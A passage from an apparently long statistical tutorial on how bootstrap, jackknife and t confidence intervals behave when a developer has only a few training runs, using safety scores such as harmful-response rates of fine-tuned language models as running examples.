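For the models without the harmful history, the reported mean of 0.208 and standard deviation of 0.361 imply that one run complied with two requests and the others with none. The percentile interval would be 0 to 0.6 percent, which is again the full range of the scores, and the t interval would be −0.7 to 1.1 percent. Two harmful responses from one model are therefore enough to widen the t interval from zero to almost two percentage points. Neither width is a good guide to how much these recipes vary. The models also differed internally in ways the zero scores did not show, since after a further 200 harmful training examples, those with the harmful history complied with 45 percent of requests and the others with 33 percent.

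### Resampling runs, prompts or both

So far each run has contributed a single number. But the developer also has the individual responses to every prompt, and can redraw the runs, the prompts or both. These choices correspond to different targets:

| What the developer redraws | What stays fixed | What the interval is about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs, each with all its responses | The prompts | The seed mean on this test |
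| Prompts, each with the responses of all K models | The K trained models | The average rate of these K models on further prompts of the same kind |
| Runs and prompts | Only the recipe and the source of prompts | The seed mean over further prompts of the same kind |

Suppose each of the five models in the example answered the same 440 prompts once. Resampling the runs gives the mean a standard error of 2.3 points. Resampling the prompts gives about 0.6 if the models' failures are independent, and at most 1.3 if they fail on the same prompts. The prompt bootstrap looks much more precise because it keeps the same five models in every resample, which leaves out the variation between training runs.

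*SafeEvo* (2026) compared two ways of fine-tuning for safety, one that updates a selected "circuit" within the network and one that updates a random selection of the same size. Each had four training seeds. The paper averages over the seeds and resamples the 159 test prompts, and all three of its intervals for the difference exclude zero. Those intervals apply to the models already trained, not to new seeds. The Llama runs give better evidence about seeds, because the worst circuit run had an attack success rate of 8.81 percent and the best of 18 random-selection runs had 11.32 percent. If the four circuit runs were exchangeable with the other 18, the probability that they would have the four lowest rates would be 1 in 7,315.

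In *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), the choice of what to resample changed a conclusion. The researchers trained with five seeds on data from many households. When they averaged the seeds and resampled only the households, one effect was 0.0037 with an interval from 0.0004 to 0.0075. When they also resampled the seeds, the interval was −0.0031 to 0.0128, and they reported a null result.

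In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) introduced the Multi-Bootstrap, which resamples both seeds and test items. They pretrained the language model BERT 25 times with different seeds and used the copies to study gender bias, measured as the correlation between a model's pronoun errors and the real share of women in 60 occupations. Training on text with swapped pronouns from the start lowered the correlation by 0.064 compared with continuing to train an existing model on that text. Resampling only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, which would suggest a clear improvement, but resampling only the occupations gave 0.053, and resampling both gave 0.132.

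In each Multi-Bootstrap resample, every selected model must answer the *same* redrawn prompts, because an unusually hard prompt affects all the models together. If the developer drew separate prompts for each model, a hard prompt would affect one model at a time, and its effect would mostly average out.

Sellam and colleagues prove that the method works as the numbers of seeds and test examples both grow. They use 25 seeds, far more than most developers can afford, and adding prompts can't make up for having only three seeds. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) has the same problem with prompts instead of runs. Its test prompts come from only three or four sentence templates, so its nested bootstrap first resamples the templates and then the items within them. The paper cautions that the intervals rest on very few top-level groups and reports simpler intervals alongside them. With three templates,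 one resample in nine contains a single template repeated three times.

Yang and colleagues also use a bootstrap that redraws runs and prompts, but they compute t intervals from the three run averages for their main charts.

### Counting the same noise twice

Redrawing at every level sounds like the cautious choice, and it is, but part of the extra width is an artifact. In terms of the four parts of a run score described earlier, the average variance that the bootstrap reports when it redraws both runs and prompts is

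(1 − 1/K) × V(seed)/K + (1 − 1/n) × V(prompt)/n + c × [ V(seed × prompt) + V(response)/R ]/(K × n),

where c = (2 − 1/K)(2 − 1/n) − 1. The correct variance has 1 in place of all three multipliers. With many runs and prompts, the first two multipliers are close to 1, but c is close to 3. The reason is that noise belonging to one model's answer to one prompt varies in the resamples when the model is redrawn, again when the prompt is redrawn, and once more through the combination of the two.

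The overcounting is usually harmless because the last term is divided by K × n. For the 30 reinforcement-learning agents without memory that played on 64 maps, the correct standard error was 4.0 points. The formula gives about 4.2 points for the two-way bootstrap.

Whether to redraw the inner level matters more when that level is noisy. Engineers at the job-search company Indeed simulated a language model that classifies inputs with 70 percent accuracy, using 200 inputs and five answers to each. When they redrew the inputs and kept each input's five answers, their 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy 95.2 percent of the time. When they redrew the answers as well, coverage rose to 98.9 percent and the intervals were 31 percent wider. The differences between inputs already included the variation between repeated answers, so redrawing the answers counted that variation twice.

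The same advice applies to an interval for the seed mean on a fixed test: redraw the runs and keep each run's responses together. (The simulation had 200 top-level units, so its good coverage says nothing about resampling five runs.)

### Four runs and all 256 resamples

Behbahani, Javanmardi and colleagues used the bootstrap on four runs in *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (July 2026), and were unusually careful in their claims. They had only 86 real photographs for training a recycling-bin camera to recognize waste, and tested whether artificial images would help. They trained seven main configurations with the same four seeds and listed all 4⁴ = 256 resamples for each configuration.

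Training on real photographs alone gave an average detection score of 0.691, with a percentile interval from 0.665 to 0.722. Adding images with replaced backgrounds lowered the average to 0.560, with a percentile interval from 0.499 to 0.619. For the second result, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.076, so a t interval would run from 0.44 to 0.68, twice as wide as the percentile interval.

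Behbahani and colleagues call the intervals descriptive. They say that four observations are too few to reliably estimate the distribution of training runs, that an interval excluding zero indicates agreement among these runs and not statistical significance, and that the intervals omit the uncertainty from a test set of 31 photographs. They also plot every seed's score, which helps readers see when one seed differs from the rest. In one experiment, pasting hands into the images improved the average score by 0.034, with an interval from −0.063 to 0.199, but one seed reached 0.739 while the other three scored between about 0.47 and 0.60.

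An earlier version of that experiment gave an improvement of 0.088, with an interval from 0.007 to 0.183. The researchers then found that two of the six pasted hands came from test photographs, so they discarded the result and retrained all four seeds. Every run had the same leak, so resampling could not have revealed it.

### Three pairs of runs

Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, proposes a protocol for deciding whether a small improvement is real when a laboratory can afford only a few runs. For each seed, the researcher trains the old recipe and the new one and subtracts the scores. Pairing helps if the two scores tend to rise and fall together, because

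Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

If sharing a seed doesn't make two runs' scores move together, their covariance is near zero and pairing them doesn't help. Behbahani and colleagues, who also paired their seeds, note that two runs with the same seed still train differently when their training images differ.

The researcher then computes a BCa interval from the differences and runs a *sign-flip test*. This test assumes that if the recipes were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. It repeatedly flips the signs at random, and the p-value is how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. The protocol accepts an improvement only if the interval is entirely above zero and the p-value is below 0.05.

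Du computed BCa intervals from three seeds on image and text classifiers. In five of the six comparisons between different recipes, the interval was entirely above zero. For one text classifier, the average improvement was 1.03 points, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.20. In three of the six comparisons, including this one, the lower end equals the difference the paper reports for a single run. This is expected because three differences have only ten distinct resamples, and it means that one pair of runs determined the lower end of the interval.

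The sign-flip test rejected all six, and Du presents this as deliberate caution. But three differences have only eight possible patterns of signs, and the all-positive and all-negative patterns are always at least as extreme as the observed one. The p-value therefore can't be lower than 2/8 = 0.25, apart from small random errors in the simulation. Even a new recipe that gained 50 points with every seed would fail, so with three seeds the protocol can never support a claim of improvement, whatever the data. Du expects it to detect moderate improvements with five or more seeds, but with five the lowest possible p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625, so the protocol needs at least six.

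The control experiments have a similar flaw. To check for false alarms, Du compared a recipe with itself, using the same seeds. Every difference was zero, and the interval was 0.00 to 0.00. This confirms that training was reproducible on that computer. A valid check would have compared the recipe with itself under different seeds, where the scores would vary and the interval could be wrong.

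## How often the intervals contain the true value with few runs

The five scores in the example gave upper limits between 11 and 32 percent, depending on the method, and we can't tell from the scores which limit is right. Mathematics and simulations both show that with three to ten runs, most nominal 95 percent intervals contain the true value less than 95 percent of the time, and far less often if the recipe occasionally produces a much worse model.

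### What the theory guarantees

Suppose the run scores are independent draws from one population whose variance is finite and greater than zero. If μ is the seed mean, the distribution of

√K × (x̄ − μ)/s

gets closer to a standard normal distribution as K grows. The bootstrap version, √K × (x̄* − x̄)/s, has the same limit. The coverage of the jackknife and bootstrap intervals for a mean therefore approaches 95 percent, and so does their coverage for smooth summaries such as a ratio of means. Jain, Hickernell and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo*, call an interval with this kind of guarantee *asymptotic*, and give the t interval as the best-known example.

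Separate runs of one recipe meet these conditions, but five runs are far from the limit. A 95 percent interval should lie entirely below the seed mean in 2.5 percent of repetitions and entirely above it in another 2.5 percent. The errors in these one-sided rates shrink in proportion to 1/K for BCa and the bootstrap-t, so going from 5 runs to 20 should cut them to about a quarter. For the other intervals, the errors shrink in proportion to 1/√K, so the same increase should cut them to about half. How fast the errors shrink doesn't tell us how large they were with 5 runs, and Hesterberg warns that an interval whose errors shrink more slowly can still be better in small samples.

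The number of runs needed also depends on the population, which the developer doesn't know. Enough runs will bring the coverage close to 95 percent for any one recipe, but no single number of runs is enough for every recipe. The lecture notes *uniformity topics* make this point about the t-test, which has the problem even when every population considered has a finite variance.

### Why no method works for every unbounded score

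In 1956, Bahadur and Savage proved that no cleverer method can solve this problem if the scores have no limits. As Jain and colleagues describe it, the theorem applies to any collection of populations that meets three conditions:

1. Every population has a finite mean.
2. For every number m, some population in the collection has mean m.
3. Every mixture of two populations in the collection also belongs to it.

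If a method has at least 95 percent coverage for every population in such a collection, its interval must also contain any number other than the true value at least 95 percent of the time, whichever population the data come from. The intervals are therefore useless for locating the true value, even though the method is valid.

The proof mixes a population F with a tiny share ε of a second population, whose mean is so extreme that the mixture has mean m. All K runs come from F with probability (1 − ε)ᴷ, which is close to 1, so the data almost always look as they would without the mixing. The interval must contain m 95 percent of the time when the runs are drawn from the mixture, so it must also contain m about 95 percent of the time when they are drawn from F alone. Because ε can be arbitrarily small, the figure for F must be the full 95 percent.

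For example, suppose a run's score is the money an AI agent loses while managing an account. If one run in a million lost an extra 50 million dollars, the mean loss would be 50 dollars higher, but five runs would almost never include such a loss. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents the theorem as a classical hardness result for unbounded quantities.

The theorem does not apply to harmful-response rates because they lie between 0 and 100 percent, so one run in a million can change their mean by at most 0.0001 percentage points. A known range violates the second condition, since no population of percentages has a mean of 500. Intervals with guaranteed coverage therefore exist for bounded scores even with only a few runs, although the simplest, Hoeffding's, would span 0 to 69 percent in the example. A later section covers better choices.

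*Can we have it all?* (2025) constructs intervals that are valid at every sample size without a known range, by restricting the population's moments (averages of powers of the scores) instead. Knowing only a lower limit on the scores is not enough. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) studies quantities that can't be negative but can be arbitrarily large. For those, the possibility of rare, extremely large values rules out a useful upper limit on the mean, which is the limit that matters most for safety.

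Bounded scores make a valid interval possible, but the t interval and the bootstrap can still be invalid because their coverage depends on the shape of the population.

### The shortfall when scores are normal

Normal scores are the easiest case to calculate. Once the developer has the K scores, the variance of a resampled mean is exactly

Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²/K² = (K − 1)/K × s²/K.

The bootstrap standard error is therefore smaller than the ordinary one by a factor of √((K − 1)/K). With five runs the factor is 0.894, which turns the example's standard error of 2.55 points into 2.28. The percentile interval also has nothing like the t multiplier to allow for the uncertainty in s. For roughly symmetric scores, its ends are close to

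x̄ ± 1.96 × √((K − 1)/K) × s/√K.

If the scores are normally distributed, (x̄ − μ)/(s/√K) follows a t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. The percentile interval's coverage is approximately the probability that this ratio lies within 1.96 × √((K − 1)/K) of zero. A jackknife interval that uses 1.96 has the correct standard error but the wrong multiplier, so its coverage is the probability that the ratio lies within 1.96 of zero.

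| Runs | Percentile interval | Jackknife with 1.96 | t interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 75% | 81% | 95% |
| 4 | 81% | 86% | 95% |
| 5 | 85% | 88% | 95% |
| 10 | 90% | 92% | 95% |
| 20 | 93% | 94% | 95% |

With five runs, the percentile interval misses the true value about three times as often as it should. Hesterberg did the same calculation for larger samples and found that even with 80 observations, the interval misses 2.8 percent of the time on each side instead of 2.5 percent.

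With three runs, the percentile interval is the range of the scores, so it misses the seed mean only if all three scores fall on the same side of it. If each score is equally likely to be above or below the mean, the probability of a miss is 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4. Coverage is therefore 75 percent for every continuous symmetric population. The four-run intervals of Behbahani and colleagues have a calculated coverage of about 81 percent, which supports their decision to call those intervals descriptive.

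In Hesterberg's simulations with normal populations, the percentile and basic intervals also did poorly in small samples, while the t and bootstrap-t intervals did very well. The percentile interval does somewhat worse than expected from the formula because its ends also respond to chance skewness in the sample. Hesterberg considers it backward to turn to the bootstrap because a sample seems too small for classical methods, as people often do.

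### One bad run in ten

The t interval's 95 percent depends on the normal distribution. Suppose instead that a recipe produces a model with a 2 percent harmful-response rate nine times out of ten, and one with a 60 percent rate the tenth time. The seed mean is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 60 = 7.8 percent. A developer who does five runs will see one of the following:

| Bad runs among the five | Probability | t interval | Percentile interval | Contains 7.8? |
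| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 59.0% | 2 to 2 | 2 to 2 | No |
| 1 | 32.8% | −18.6 to 45.8 | 2 to 36.8 | Yes |
| 2 | 7.3% | −14.2 to 64.6 | 2 to 48.4 | Yes |
| 3 or more | 0.9% | Varies | Varies | Sometimes |

The chance that none of the five models is bad is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. In that case, all five scores are the same, so every interval in the previous two sections has zero width or is undefined. Small differences between the good models would widen the intervals slightly, but not nearly enough to reach 7.8.

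Overall, the t interval contains the true value 41 percent of the time and the percentile interval 40 percent. The developer most often gets a short, reassuring interval that misses the true value, and otherwise gets one too wide to be of much use.

It takes 29 runs to bring the chance of seeing no bad models below 5 percent. The t interval then has about 95 percent coverage, but this is partly luck, because coverage falls to about 83 percent with 31 runs. If exactly one of 29 runs is bad, the interval's upper end is 8.1 percent and the interval contains the seed mean. If exactly one of 31 is bad, which has a probability of 13 percent, the upper end is only 7.7 percent and the interval misses the seed mean.

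Rare failures of this kind occur in practice. On PuddleWorld, a simple navigation task, the reinforcement-learning algorithm DQN performs very badly in about one run in twenty, so a set of ten runs has about a 60 percent chance of including no such failure.

A population with two equally common groups is less likely to produce a misleading interval, but three runs are still too few. All three fall in the same group a quarter of the time, and an interval computed from them can then be short and far from the mean. With five runs, the chance that all fall in the same group is 6 percent. Feng and colleagues' shortest-path results suggest that safety scores can form groups like these.

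### Simulations with yes-or-no results

If a population has only two possible scores, they are equivalent to right and wrong answers on a different scale, so coverage studies of such answers apply directly. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) simulated right and wrong answers for a range of true success rates and sample sizes. With a success rate of 80 percent or more and fewer than 50 observations, the percentile interval's coverage was routinely below 95 percent and quite erratic. BCa was better, but its coverage reliably reached 95 percent only with more than 50 observations and a success rate below 90 percent. If good runs count as successes, the recipe with one bad run in ten has a success rate of exactly 90 percent, which is just outside that range.

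Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, studied intervals for small language-model tests, including the usual normal-based intervals and the percentile bootstrap. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each accuracy and test size (3, 10, 30 or 100 questions), they simulated 200 tests. Both methods had coverage well below their nominal level in small tests, even though the bootstrap used 10,000 resamples for each test. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95 percent normal-based interval had only 92.5 percent coverage.

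With three questions, the bootstrap's coverage is 50 percent if the true accuracy is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. Half the time, all three answers are wrong or all three are right, and the interval is 0 to 0 or 100 to 100, which misses any accuracy in between. Otherwise, the interval is 0 to 100, which contains every possible accuracy.

The observations in these simulations are test questions, not training runs. But a developer does the same calculation, with far fewer observations, when they grade each trained model pass or fail and report the share that failed with a bootstrap interval.

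### How many observations a skewed population needs

Hesterberg also simulated samples from a skewed population, the exponential distribution. For most sample sizes, the simulation drew 10,000 samples, with 10,000 resamples from each for the bootstrap intervals. With every method, too many intervals fell entirely below the true mean, because samples with few large values have both a low mean and a small standard deviation.

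Hesterberg then estimated how many observations each method needs before its miss rate on each side is within a tenth of the correct 2.5 percent:

| Interval | Observations needed |
| --- | --- |
| Bootstrap-t | 101 |
| Percentile | 2,383 |
| t | 4,815 |
| Basic | More than 8,000 |

The percentile interval needs fewer observations than the t interval to be accurate because it partly corrects for skewness. But with 34 observations or fewer, the t interval was more accurate because its extra width mattered more than its symmetric shape. A developer with five runs is well within the range where the percentile interval is worse.

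A tenth is a strict standard. Hesterberg's large-sample formula for the t interval's one-sided error is approximately

γ/(6√K) × (2z² + 1) × φ(z),

where γ is the population's skewness, z is 1.96 and φ is the height of the normal curve. For an exponential population, γ is 2. Suppose the developer would tolerate a 5 percent miss rate on the dangerous side, twice the correct rate. The formula still calls for about 46 runs. The error is proportional to skewness, so a population half as skewed would need about a quarter as many.

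Five runs are too few to show which case applies. The skewness computed from five scores can never exceed 1.5, which is less than the skewness of an exponential population. The scores in the running example have a skewness of 1.36, close to this maximum, so they give little idea of how skewed the recipe's scores are. This also limits BCa and the bootstrap-t, which estimate the skewness from the same five scores.

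Results on real data also suggest that no single minimum sample size works in every case. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, tested intervals on 24 medical-imaging tasks, with 19 trained models for each type of task. They resampled test cases and kept the models fixed. Reliable intervals needed from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the performance measure, the way of averaging and the type of task.

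### Pooling runs over 26 games

Agarwal and colleagues recommended bootstrap intervals for scores combined over many tasks, with as few as 3 to 10 runs per task. Because their advice is about combined scores, it need not contradict these results. They tested it with DER, an algorithm that learns to play Atari video games, using 200 training runs for each of 26 games. They treated the combined score from all 200 runs as the truth, drew 10,000 smaller sets of K runs, and counted how many of the resulting intervals contained that score. Their *stratified bootstrap* redraws the runs separately within each game before combining the games.

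Percentile intervals had good coverage with 10 runs per game, both for the median game score and for the *interquartile mean*, the average of the middle half of all run scores. With 3 runs per game, the intervals were too narrow. The BCa interval did worse than the percentile interval, although in theory it is more accurate for large samples.

Coverage was much worse for the mean score in a single game. It took at least 20 to 30 runs to get close to 95 percent, and in many games it was still below 95 percent with 30. With 100 runs per game, Agarwal's team also found that most games' scores were skewed, had long tails or had several peaks.

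Pooling 26 games helps because their errors partly cancel, and the average error is closer to normal than the error in any one game. The standard error also varies much less when it combines 26 estimates of spread, so 1.96 is nearly the right multiplier. But pooling doesn't remove the factor of √((K − 1)/K), because the bootstrap understates the variance in every game by the same proportion. If this were the only problem, intervals for an average over many games would have coverage of 89 percent with 3 runs per game, 92 percent with 5 and 94 percent with 10. This fits the finding that 10 runs were enough and 3 were not.

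Agarwal's method of checking coverage slightly overstates it, because the smaller sets came from the same 200 runs used to calculate the "true" score. This hardly matters for sets of 10, but a set of 100 contains half of those runs. The researchers suggest that coverage above 95 percent in their larger sets was probably due to calculating the "true" score from a finite number of runs.

A developer can't get the same benefit by giving five language models 26 safety tests. In the Atari experiment, DER trained separately on each game, so a bad run on one game had no effect on the others. The same five language models would take all 26 safety tests, and a model that is unusually harmful on one test may be so on many. The deviations in its scores would then add up instead of canceling. The interquartile mean is also a risky summary for safety, because it discards the worst quarter of the scores.

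*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) simulated a similar pooled design for agents that operate computer programs, with ten scenarios per program and three attempts at each task. Resampling only the attempts gave 86 percent coverage, close to the 89 percent that the factor of √((K − 1)/K) alone would produce. Coverage fell to 60 percent when scenarios within a program differed more from one another. Resampling scenarios, software configurations and attempts together gave 100 percent coverage in both cases, but the intervals were about five times as wide. Coverage stayed at 100 percent when the number of resamples increased from 100 to 2,000, so the choice of what to resample mattered far more than the number of resamples.

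### Eight algorithms at once

A second reinforcement-learning study reached much more pessimistic conclusions about the bootstrap. *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Scott Jordan, White and colleagues, 2024) compared eight algorithms on 14 small environments. (This is not the Jordan who trained the 60,000 image classifiers.) The environments took so little compute that the researchers could run every algorithm about 334,000 times on each and treat the results as the true population. They then drew 1,000 datasets at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per algorithm and environment, and computed percentile intervals from 10,000 resamples.

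An experiment counted as a success only if all eight intervals contained the true values at once. To make this likely, the researchers divided the permitted 5 percent failure rate by 112, the number of pairs of algorithm and environment, which gave each interval a nominal level of 99.96 percent. The number of runs needed depended on how they weighted the environments and the baseline algorithms that they used to put scores on a common scale:

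| Weighting | Runs needed per algorithm and environment |
| --- | --- |
| Adversarial for both environments and baselines | 10 |
| Equal for both | 50 |
| Adversarial for environments only | 100 |

*Adversarial* weights come from a mathematical game designed so that no algorithm can rank first merely because the weights favor it. These figures come from a chart caption, which is inconsistent with the paper's main text about equal weights. The main text says that equal weights need more than 100 runs. Overall, the paper advises against relying on bootstrap intervals for general benchmarks with fewer than 100 runs.

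Scott Jordan and colleagues attribute the good result for fully adversarial weights to very wide intervals, which often could not separate the algorithms. Identifying the best algorithm could take 1,000 runs or more.

The failures with equal weights are more serious than a 5 percent target suggests. If each of the eight intervals had contained the true value 99.96 percent of the time, as intended, at least one would have missed in no more than 0.4 percent of experiments. With too few runs, at least one missed in more than 5 percent, over ten times as often. The percentile interval is least reliable at such high confidence levels, because its ends depend on the most unusual resamples of a handful of scores.

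Several differences explain why the two groups give such different advice:

| | Agarwal and colleagues | Scott Jordan and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals that must be right | One at a time | All eight together |
| Summary | Median or interquartile mean | Mean, including the worst runs |
| Scale for the scores | Fixed reference scores for each game | Average scores of other algorithms, estimated from the same data |
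| Acceptable number of runs | 10 per game | 10, 50 or 100, depending on the weights |

Requiring all eight intervals to contain their true values is a much harder test. Scott Jordan's team also used a mean instead of an interquartile mean because they cared about reliability and wanted one terrible run to affect the result. Their scaling adds uncertainty because it divides one estimated score by another, and the ratio can be very unstable when the denominator is small.

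A developer with one recipe and one safety score has only one interval to get right, which is easier than Scott Jordan's problem, but has no other independently trained tasks to pool. The closest match is Agarwal's result for single games, where 20 to 30 runs were a minimum and often not enough.

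## Resampling the training data and retraining

All the intervals so far use finished runs of one recipe, so they don't measure how the score would change if the developer had collected different training examples. To study that, a developer can leave out or redraw training examples, train a new network on the altered set, and score it. This resamples training examples instead of runs. Suppose the recipe fine-tunes a model on n = 1,000 examples of safe answers.

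The textbook formulas assume that the same data always give the same result, as they do for a mean. But two training runs on the same 1,000 examples with different random seeds give different scores. When a model is retrained on resampled data, both the new data and the new seed affect its score, and the formulas treat the whole difference as an effect of the data.

### The jackknife multiplies seed noise

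Suppose the choice of examples makes no difference at all, so the refits differ only by independent seed noise with variance v. Leaving out each example once gives n scores. The average value of their squared deviations, added up, is

(n − 1) × v.

The jackknife multiplies this sum by (n − 1)/n, so its variance estimate averages

(n − 1)² × v/n,

or roughly n times the seed variance. If the seed standard deviation is 1 point, the jackknife standard error is about 31.6 points. The correct answer is 0 for the effect of the data and 1 for the score of a single run. A larger training set makes the error worse.

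For a mean, this multiplication correctly scales the small leave-one-out changes up to the size of the change a new sample would cause. With 1,000 examples, the factor is about 32, and it also multiplies the seed noise.

Leaving out whole blocks of examples reduces the problem. For g blocks, the formula becomes (g − 1)² × v/g:

| Blocks left out in turn | Networks to train | Standard error from seed noise of 1 point |
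| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 (single examples) | 1,000 | 31.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.2 |

Three blocks give nearly the right answer for one run, but each network trains without a third of the data, and the standard error depends on only three scores.

Statisticians met the same problem with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on its own bootstrap sample. Wager, Hastie and Efron (2013), in *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests*, showed that with B trees, the jackknife variance is too large by about

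1.7 × n × v/B,

where v is now the variance between trees. In an example with 164 patients and 500 resampled fits, the uncorrected estimate was about twice what it should have been. The excess is predictable, so they estimate it and subtract it.

Subtraction works less well when each refit means training an expensive network. With 1,000 left-out examples, one run for each, and seed noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the noise adds 998 squared points to the variance estimate on average. If the noise is normal, this amount varies by about 45 squared points from one experiment to the next. Subtracting 998 doesn't remove that variation, which would hide a data effect with a standard deviation of 5 points (25 squared points). Averaging several runs for each left-out example would help, but reducing the noise contribution to 1 squared point takes about 1,000 runs per example, or a million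 in total.

### Reusing the seed number

Giving every refit the same seed does not hold the training randomness fixed, because removing one example shifts the later ones into different batches, so the same random numbers apply to different data. Even if the developer keeps the batches aligned, small changes can change the result of training, as Feng's team found when they changed only the rounding. Ben Arie and Gorfine (2024), in *Confidence Intervals and Simultaneous Confidence Bands Based on Deep Learning*, note that users can easily control some random steps, such as the split between training and validation data, but not others, such as the division into batches.

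For the jackknife to be useful, a shared seed would have to make the noise in the refits almost identical. If the noise had a correlation of 0.9 between refits, only a tenth of its variance would be unshared, but the standard error would still be about 10 points. Reducing it to 1 point would take a correlation of 0.999.

Another way to keep refits close together is to start each one from the previous refit's weights. *Uncertainty Quantification in CNN Through the Bootstrap of Convex Neural Networks* (2026) does this and needs about a tenth as many training steps. It uses networks with a convex training problem, which has no separate minima, so the starting point should matter little. An ordinary network could stay near the previous solution. The refits would then be more alike than networks trained from scratch, and the interval would leave out much of the seed noise.

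### One run per bootstrap sample

The bootstrap doesn't multiply seed noise by n. Each bootstrap sample draws 1,000 examples with replacement, which changes the data about as much as collecting a new training set would. If D is the variance that new data would cause, the variance among the refits' scores is approximately

D + v.

This is right for the score of one run, which depends on one training set and one draw of seed noise. It is too large for the average of K runs on one training set, because that average has variance D + v/K.

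The bootstrap variance also depends on the center from which the refits' scores are measured, which in many formulas is the original score. If the original score comes from a single run, it has its own seed noise, and Ben Arie and Gorfine show that the variance becomes D + 2v (plus a covariance term if the data and seed effects are related).

In the running example, the seed variance is 32.5. Suppose that new training data would add a standard deviation of 3 points, so D is 9:

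| Calculation | Variance | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct value for one run | 9 + 32.5 | 6.4 |
| Correct value for the mean of five runs | 9 + 32.5/5 | 3.9 |
| One run per resample, measured from the refits' own mean | 9 + 32.5 | 6.4 |
| One run per resample, measured from one original run | 9 + 2 × 32.5 | 8.6 |
| Five runs per resample, measured from the refits' own mean | 9 + 32.5/5 | 3.9 |

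Bootstrap samples also contain repeats. On average, a sample of 1,000 includes only about 632 different examples, so the refits learn from less varied data than the original model did. If that makes the refits less safe, their average score also shifts. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) instead keep every example and give each a random positive weight, which they expect to suit neural networks better.

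### Centering on an ensemble

Ben Arie and Gorfine's *ensemble-based bootstrap* removes the second copy of the seed noise:

1. Train M networks on the original data with different random choices, and average their predictions. They used M = 100.
2. Draw B bootstrap samples and train one network on each. They used B = 200.
3. Record how far each bootstrap network's prediction falls from the average in step 1.
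4. Use the percentiles of these differences to build an interval around the prediction of one original network, as in the basic bootstrap interval.

Averaging 100 networks makes the center's seed noise negligible, so the variance of the differences is D + v. The method takes M + B training runs, or 300 here.

They tested it on networks that predict survival curves, which give a patient's probability of being alive at each later time. The simulations used 1,000 to 10,000 patients and five kinds of data, with 100 repetitions of each configuration. The ordinary bootstrap, centered on one run, produced bands that were too wide and contained the true curve too often in every setting. The new method's coverage was reasonably close to the nominal level, but in one setting it depended heavily on the number of layers in the network.

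A developer who needs only a standard error can skip the 100 extra networks, because the spread of the bootstrap scores around their own mean is also D + v. The ensemble is useful if networks retrained on resampled data are systematically better or worse than the original, because measuring from the bootstrap mean would hide that shift.

The method gives an interval for one network. Ben Arie and Gorfine say that it is still computationally impractical to compute an interval for the ensemble average, which a developer reporting a mean over several runs would want. They also have to assume that the network's predictions have little bias. *Confidence Interval Construction and Conditional Variance Estimation with Dense ReLU Networks* (2024) builds intervals that account for this bias, and reports better coverage and shorter intervals than several bootstrap methods. The comparison used up to 2,500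 bootstrap samples per method.

### Averaging several runs per resample

The most direct way to get an interval for the mean of five runs is to train five networks on each bootstrap sample and average their scores. With 200 samples, this takes 1,000 training runs.

Two runs per sample are enough in principle, because the subtraction that separated retraining from response noise also separates D from v. With s² now the variance between the samples' average scores and w² the average variance between runs on the same sample,

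s² − w²/2

estimates D. The standard error for a mean of five runs is then the square root of the estimated D plus w²/5. Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate*, use a random-effects model, which separates variances in the same way, to bootstrap cross-validation scores. Their unwanted noise comes from randomly splitting the data into training and test sets, and people often average several hundred splits to reduce it. Repeating all those splits for every bootstrap sample would be very slow.

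Separating the variances still takes many runs when seed noise is large. With D = 9 and v = 32.5, 40 training runs (two on each of 20 samples) would give an estimate of D with a standard deviation of about 9.7 if both effects are normal, so the estimate would often be negative. With 400 runs on 200 samples, the standard deviation would fall to about 3.

The *cheap bootstrap* reduces the number of samples instead. In the version that Lam (2022), in *A Cheap Bootstrap Method for Fast Inference*, proposes for summaries without computational noise, the interval is

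θ̂ ± t × S, where S² = Σ(θ̂*ᵦ − θ̂)²/B.

Here θ̂ is the original estimate, θ̂*ᵦ is the estimate from bootstrap sample b, and t is a Student t quantile with B degrees of freedom. In large datasets, the error of the original estimate and the difference between a resampled estimate and the original are approximately independent and normal, with the same variance. Their ratio therefore has a known t distribution, even with one resample. Lam tested this by estimating a quantile from 100 observations, and the nominal 95 percent interval contained the true value 92 percent of the time with one resample and 93 percent with two.

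Using fewer resamples saves computation but widens the interval. The multiplier is 12.71 with one resample and 2.78 with four. Suppose the developer trains five networks on the original data and five on each of four bootstrap samples, 25 in total. S would be about √(9 + 2 × 6.5) = 4.7 points, so the interval would extend about 13 points in each direction. The seed noise of the original five runs affects every difference, which makes the interval wider than necessary and breaks the independence that the simple formula requires. Lam develops a separate version for noisy computations that accounts for this dependence.

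*Subsampling to Enhance Efficiency in Input Uncertainty Quantification* (Lam and Qian, 2018) reduces the computation needed for a similar two-level problem in computer simulation by drawing smaller datasets. The total number of simulation runs has to grow faster than the dataset with the ordinary bootstrap, but doesn't have to grow with this method. Applying the method to safety training would require knowing how the effect of the data changes with the size of the training set. A model fine-tuned on 100 safe answers may behave very differently from one fine-tuned on 1,000, so rescaling the variance from the smaller set could give the wrong variance for the larger one.

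### Canceling the effect of the starting weights

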